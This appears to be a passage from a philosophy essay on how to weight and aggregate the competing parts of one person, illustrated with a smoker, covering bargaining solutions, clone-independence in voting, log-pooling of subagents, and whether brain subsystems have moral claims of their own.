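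## How much weight should each part get, and can a divided person count twice?

Whether B or C ranks first can also depend on how finely the analyst divides the man. Suppose she decides that his fear for his lungs is two parts, a fear of cancer and a fear of breathlessness, which value the three options identically. As before, she scales each part's values from 0 to 1 and adds them.

| | A: a pack a day | B: a few cigarettes | C: none |
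|---|---|---|---|
| Craving | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Fear of cancer | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Fear of breathlessness | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Sum with one fear | 1 | 1.2 | 1 |
| Sum with two fears | 1 | 1.8 | 2 |

The result changes from B to C, although nothing about the man has changed. If she had instead divided the craving into one for nicotine and one for the ritual, A would have won.

Nash's bargaining rule also responds to the split, but less sharply. With the disagreement point at zero, the analyst now multiplies three values instead of two, so the fear's value enters twice. If a lottery gives C with probability *q* and B otherwise, the product is

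0.6(1 − *q*) × (0.6 + 0.4*q*)²,

which is highest when *q* is 1/6. A one-in-six chance of C therefore replaces the certainty of B. On the original scales, the craving drops from 6 points to 5 and each fear rises from 3 to 3.33. Four identical fears would raise the chance of C to a half, and nine would raise it to three-quarters.

Kalai (1977), in *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining*, showed how general this is. If we drop Nash's requirement of equal treatment and keep the others, the remaining solutions are exactly those we could get by replicating the bargainers. Under this rule, counting the fear twice is the same as giving it double weight, so an analyst who thinks she is only counting the parts is also weighting them.

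If the two fears formed a coalition, the man would return to B and each fear would drop back to 3 points. *Nash bargaining solution with coalitions and the joint bargaining paradox* treats a coalition as a single player with its members' combined preferences, and finds that forming one doesn't benefit its members in a pure bargaining situation, because they then count as one player instead of several.

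### Cloned options and cloned voters

Voting theorists have long studied a similar problem with options. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Oregon's 1934 election for governor. The Democrat won with 116,677 votes because a Republican with 86,923 and a former Republican with 95,519 split the rest.

Candidates are clones if no voter ranks any other candidate between them. A voting rule is independent of clones if removing one clone never changes whether some member of the group wins, or whether any candidate outside it wins. The Borda count fails this test. It gave A, B and C two points each when the smoker had only two parts. If we add B′, the same few cigarettes in a slightly worse brand, which both parts rank just below B, then B gets 4 points, A and C get 3 each, and B′ gets 2. Adding B′ breaks the tie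 in favour of B, even though neither part would choose B′.

Independence of clones offers little protection when the copies are imperfect. According to *Independence of Approximate Clones* (2026), any rule that agrees with majority voting when there are two options fails the condition if it is extended to near-clones, however close they are. For the smoker, quitting with patches and quitting with gum are probably near-clones.

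Splitting the fear duplicates a voter, but independence of clones concerns only candidates. A rule could satisfy it and still let two fears outvote one craving. *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (Bonifacio and Fioravanti, 2025) comes closer to the smoker's problem because it considers online polls in which someone can vote repeatedly under different names. The paper studies rules under which nobody gains by repeating their vote and nobody does worse by voting than by staying away. If voters are never indifferent between two options, these conditions together mean that a duplicate vote changes nothing. By the first condition, the voter likes the result without the duplicate at least as much as the result with it, and by the second, the voter likes the result with it at least as much, so the two results must be the same.

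A rule that ignores duplicates cannot treat all options alike. Suppose the smoker can choose only A or C, and the parts disagree. The rule can use only the fact that one ranking puts A first and another puts C first. Swapping the names of A and C leaves that information unchanged, so the rule must choose the same name as before, which means it favours one option from the start. "No cigarettes unless every part wants them" would be immune to splitting, but only because it settles every disagreement in advance against smoking. Ignoring duplicates would also be a strange way to run an election, since a vote of 99 to 1 would count the same as a vote of 1 to 99.

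### Sharing one weight among the copies

A simpler remedy is to make the two fears share the weight that the single fear had. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, include this in a theory of how agents combine. They developed it for neural networks, but they also describe people as compositions of competing drives. They represent an agent by a probability distribution over outcomes, in which a higher probability means that the agent favours the outcome more, and take the logarithm of that probability as its utility. The combined agent's probability for an outcome *o* is proportional to

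*P*₁(*o*)^*β*₁ × *P*₂(*o*)^*β*₂ × ...,

where the weights *β* add up to 1. This amounts to averaging the members' utilities and turning the average back into probabilities.

Suppose the craving gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the fear gives them 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6.

| Weights | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Craving 1/2, one fear 1/2 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Craving 1/2, two fears 1/4 each | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
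| Craving 1/3, two fears 1/3 each | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.41 |

The split makes no difference in the second row, because the two fears share the single fear's weight. Lee and colleagues prove that this holds for any split, even into parts that differ from each other, as long as the parts combine to give the original and their weights add up to its weight. In the third row, each part gets equal weight, and C becomes the most likely outcome.

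This solves the problem of consistency between levels. Once the analyst has given the fear a weight, she can divide the fear as finely as she likes. But she has to supply the weights herself, and she still has to decide whether something is a separate part or a division of an existing one. Suppose the smoker also worries about money, and this worry ranks the options as the fear does. If she treats the worry and the fear as branches of his general prudence, they share the half that the fear had. If she treats the worry as a third part, it may get a share of its own and reduce the craving's.

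She can't find the answer in the combined agent either. Lee and colleagues also prove that any agent of the kind they study can be divided into any number of different subagents, with almost any choice of weights, so the probabilities in the first row could come from two parts or two hundred.

### What could justify a weight?

Equality is the obvious default, and it goes wrong in the first table, where the analyst's list of parts determines the result.

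Suppose she instead weights each part by its influence on what the man does. Two fears that together have the same effect as one should then share its influence. Their shares are hard to measure because either fear alone might be enough to make him empty the drawer. In that case, removing only one fear wouldn't change his behaviour, so each would seem to have no influence, although removing both would change it. The Shapley value, from game theory, solves this by averaging a part's contribution over every order in which the parts could be added, which gives each fear half the credit. The more serious objection, as with bargaining, is that the craving's influence may come from addiction. By this method, smoking would become better for the man whenever a manufacturer made its cigarettes more addictive.

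Letting the man decide how much each part should count avoids both problems. He can give his fear a single weight however many parts the analyst finds in it, and he can refuse to give the craving extra weight for being strong. But people can endorse terrible weights. Someone with anorexia may want her hunger to count for nothing, and an analyst who followed her wishes would help her starve. Huck Finn would likewise have given too little weight to his sympathy for Jim.

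Weight could also depend on moral status, for example on how much a part can suffer. Suppose the craving is agonising, while the man's concern for his health is an almost unemotional plan to see his grandchildren grow up. Weighting by capacity to suffer would give the craving nearly all the weight. We have good reason to relieve his agony, but that doesn't mean he values smoking a pack a day most. Moral status may determine whom we can harm, which is a different question from how to rank a man's aims.

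Endorsement seems the best starting point of the four, because it at least uses the man's own standards. But the anorexia case shows that it needs some limit from outside those standards. The other methods might provide that limit. For example, severe suffering could be a reason not to let a person reduce a part's weight to zero.

June Ku's construction uses a mixture of weights for a person's possible continuations. One of them, likelihood, keeps the same total when a continuation is split. If the analyst divides "he talks to his doctor tomorrow" into a morning visit and an afternoon visit, the two share the original probability. Duration can also be divided this way. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2017) considers combining the attitudes of a person's different selves over a lifetime. If each self counts in proportion to how long it lasts, a year has the same total weight whether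 it contains 365 selves or 8,760. Subagents that exist at the same moment have no such quantity to divide between them.

### One person, several entries

The problem becomes more serious when an AI has to combine the values of different people. Suppose the smoker and two neighbours must choose between a bench and a parking space for their courtyard. The analyst divides the smoker into a craving and two fears, and all three want the bench. The craving wants somewhere to smoke, and the fears want him to get fresh air. Each neighbour is undivided and wants the parking space.

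If every part votes, the bench wins by 3 to 2. If the smoker's parts first agree on a single vote, the parking space wins by 2 to 1. Giving each part a vote lets one divided man outvote two undivided ones. It would also reward anyone who could persuade the analyst that they had more parts, which would be especially easy for a client of Internal Family Systems therapy who had learned to name a dozen.

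Giving everyone the same number of parts doesn't remove the disagreement. Suppose each neighbour also turns out to have three parts:

| | Parts for the bench | Parts for the parking space | Person's vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoker | 3 | 0 | Bench |
| First neighbour | 1 | 2 | Parking space |
| Second neighbour | 1 | 2 | Parking space |
| Total | 5 | 4 | Parking space, 2 to 1 |

Pooling again favours the bench, and combining within each person first again favours the parking space, although this time nobody has extra weight. The results differ because each person's single vote doesn't reflect how divided they are, much as winning a district by one vote counts the same as winning it by thousands.

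We can avoid both problems if the parts' utilities share a scale and the first stage passes on more than a winner. Let *w*ₚᵢ be the weight of part *i* of person *p*, and let *u*ₚᵢ be its utility function. If each person's weights add up to 1, the total

Σₚ Σᵢ *w*ₚᵢ*u*ₚᵢ

is the same whether we add within people first or add all the parts at once. In the first courtyard example, each of the smoker's parts has a weight of a third, so the parking space wins by 2 to 1. In the second, each neighbour gives the bench a third of a vote, and it wins by 1.67 to 1.33. Ku's two-stage construction could do this, but the rankings used in *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* lose the information that changed the second result.

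Combining the values within each person before combining across people can still leave a part of someone worse off. Lee and colleagues prove that an agent can gain by joining a group while one of its own subagents loses. For example, a household agreement to ban cigarettes might benefit a smoker on balance but leave the part of him that craves cigarettes much worse off. Whether that is a reason to object depends on whether that part has interests that matter apart from his.

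### Do parts have claims of their own?

A part of a brain could have a moral claim of its own if it were a conscious subject that could suffer. In *Do Brains Contain Many Conscious Subsystems?*, written for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Fischer, Shriver and St. Jules examine the hypothesis that brains contain subsystems with conscious states that the person who speaks for the brain can't access. One argument for it has two premises: some subsystems would be conscious if they operated alone, and being part of a larger conscious system wouldn't stop them from being conscious. The second premise draws on the philosopher Ned Block's thought experiment in which the people of China use radios to reproduce the organisation of a single human mind. If the result is conscious, one mind contains many others, because the people don't lose consciousness by taking part.

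The idea that one brain contains many subjects can seem important even if it is improbable. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so it would contain about 400 subjects if there were one for every 220 million neurons, the number in a chicken's brain. If we give each premise a probability of 0.2, the expected number is still about 17. If we also give a probability of 0.2 to the claim that 10,000 neurons are enough for a subject, the expected number rises to 68,801. This is another case of the splitting problem, because most of the increase comes from dividing the brain more finely.

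Fischer and colleagues assign very low probabilities to the claims behind the argument and advise against acting on it. On standard versions of functionalism, a state is conscious because of how it relates to the senses, to other mental states and to behaviour, and few groups of neurons are likely to have the right relations. Even conscious subsystems might not feel anything good or bad. In a related summary for Rethink Priorities, Joe Gottlieb puts the probability that even a split-brain patient contains several subjects at no more than 0.1.

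The hypothesis would also give little reason to treat the smoker's parts as separate subjects if it were true. It concerns experiences that he can't report, but he feels and complains about both the craving and the fear. A hidden subject in his visual system would have no obvious connection with either.

If we counted such subjects, we would have trouble knowing where to stop. Tomasik (2015), in *Fuzzy, Nested Minds Problematize Utilitarian Aggregation*, asks whether China minus one inessential person would be another mind with its own moral weight. We would leave out the people if we counted only the largest minds, and the mind they form together if we counted only the smallest. Counting every collection of atoms in the observable universe would give about 2 to the power of 10⁸⁰ systems, including one made from half of your brain and half of a stranger's. Tomasik finds none of the remedies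 convincing. For now, he counts the most noticeable systems at each noticeable level, which he admits is makeshift.

In *The Many-Subjects Argument against Physicalism*, Cutter uses the same difficulty to argue that physicalism is false. If it were true, your whole brain except for one neuron would be conscious too, but there is only one conscious being where you are. A physicalist could reply that these overlapping systems share a single experience. If we count pains instead of subjects, a headache is one bad thing however many overlapping systems have it. That would stop overlapping systems from multiplying a person's claims, but it wouldn't help with parts that had separate experiences.

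Another way to decide whether parts have claims is to compare them with the way we usually treat trade-offs within one person and between people. A man who goes through a week of withdrawal to gain ten healthy years needs no compensation, because he receives the benefit himself. If we put him through withdrawal so that his neighbour could have the ten years, he would have a complaint, and we would owe him compensation. John Rawls objected in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that utilitarianism treats the second kind of trade-off like the first and so ignores the distinction between persons. Parfit thought the contrast less sharp, because a person may be only weakly connected to their distant future self, and a sacrifice for that self may then resemble a sacrifice for someone else.

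The smoker who quits feels the withdrawal himself, and he later benefits from healthier lungs. As long as the same subject experiences both, his parts can matter as aspects of his good without being owed anything separately, and he should count once, however many parts he has. If the craving were a separate subject, quitting would be a trade-off of the second kind, because the craving would suffer the withdrawal and never benefit from the healthier lungs.

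This doesn't justify a rule of one vote per body. Conjoined twins can share much of a body, and nobody would halve their votes, since each has her own experiences and one twin's pleasure doesn't make up for the other's pain. If the hemispheres of a split-brain patient turned out to be separate in this way, making them share one person's weight would give each half the weight everyone else gets.
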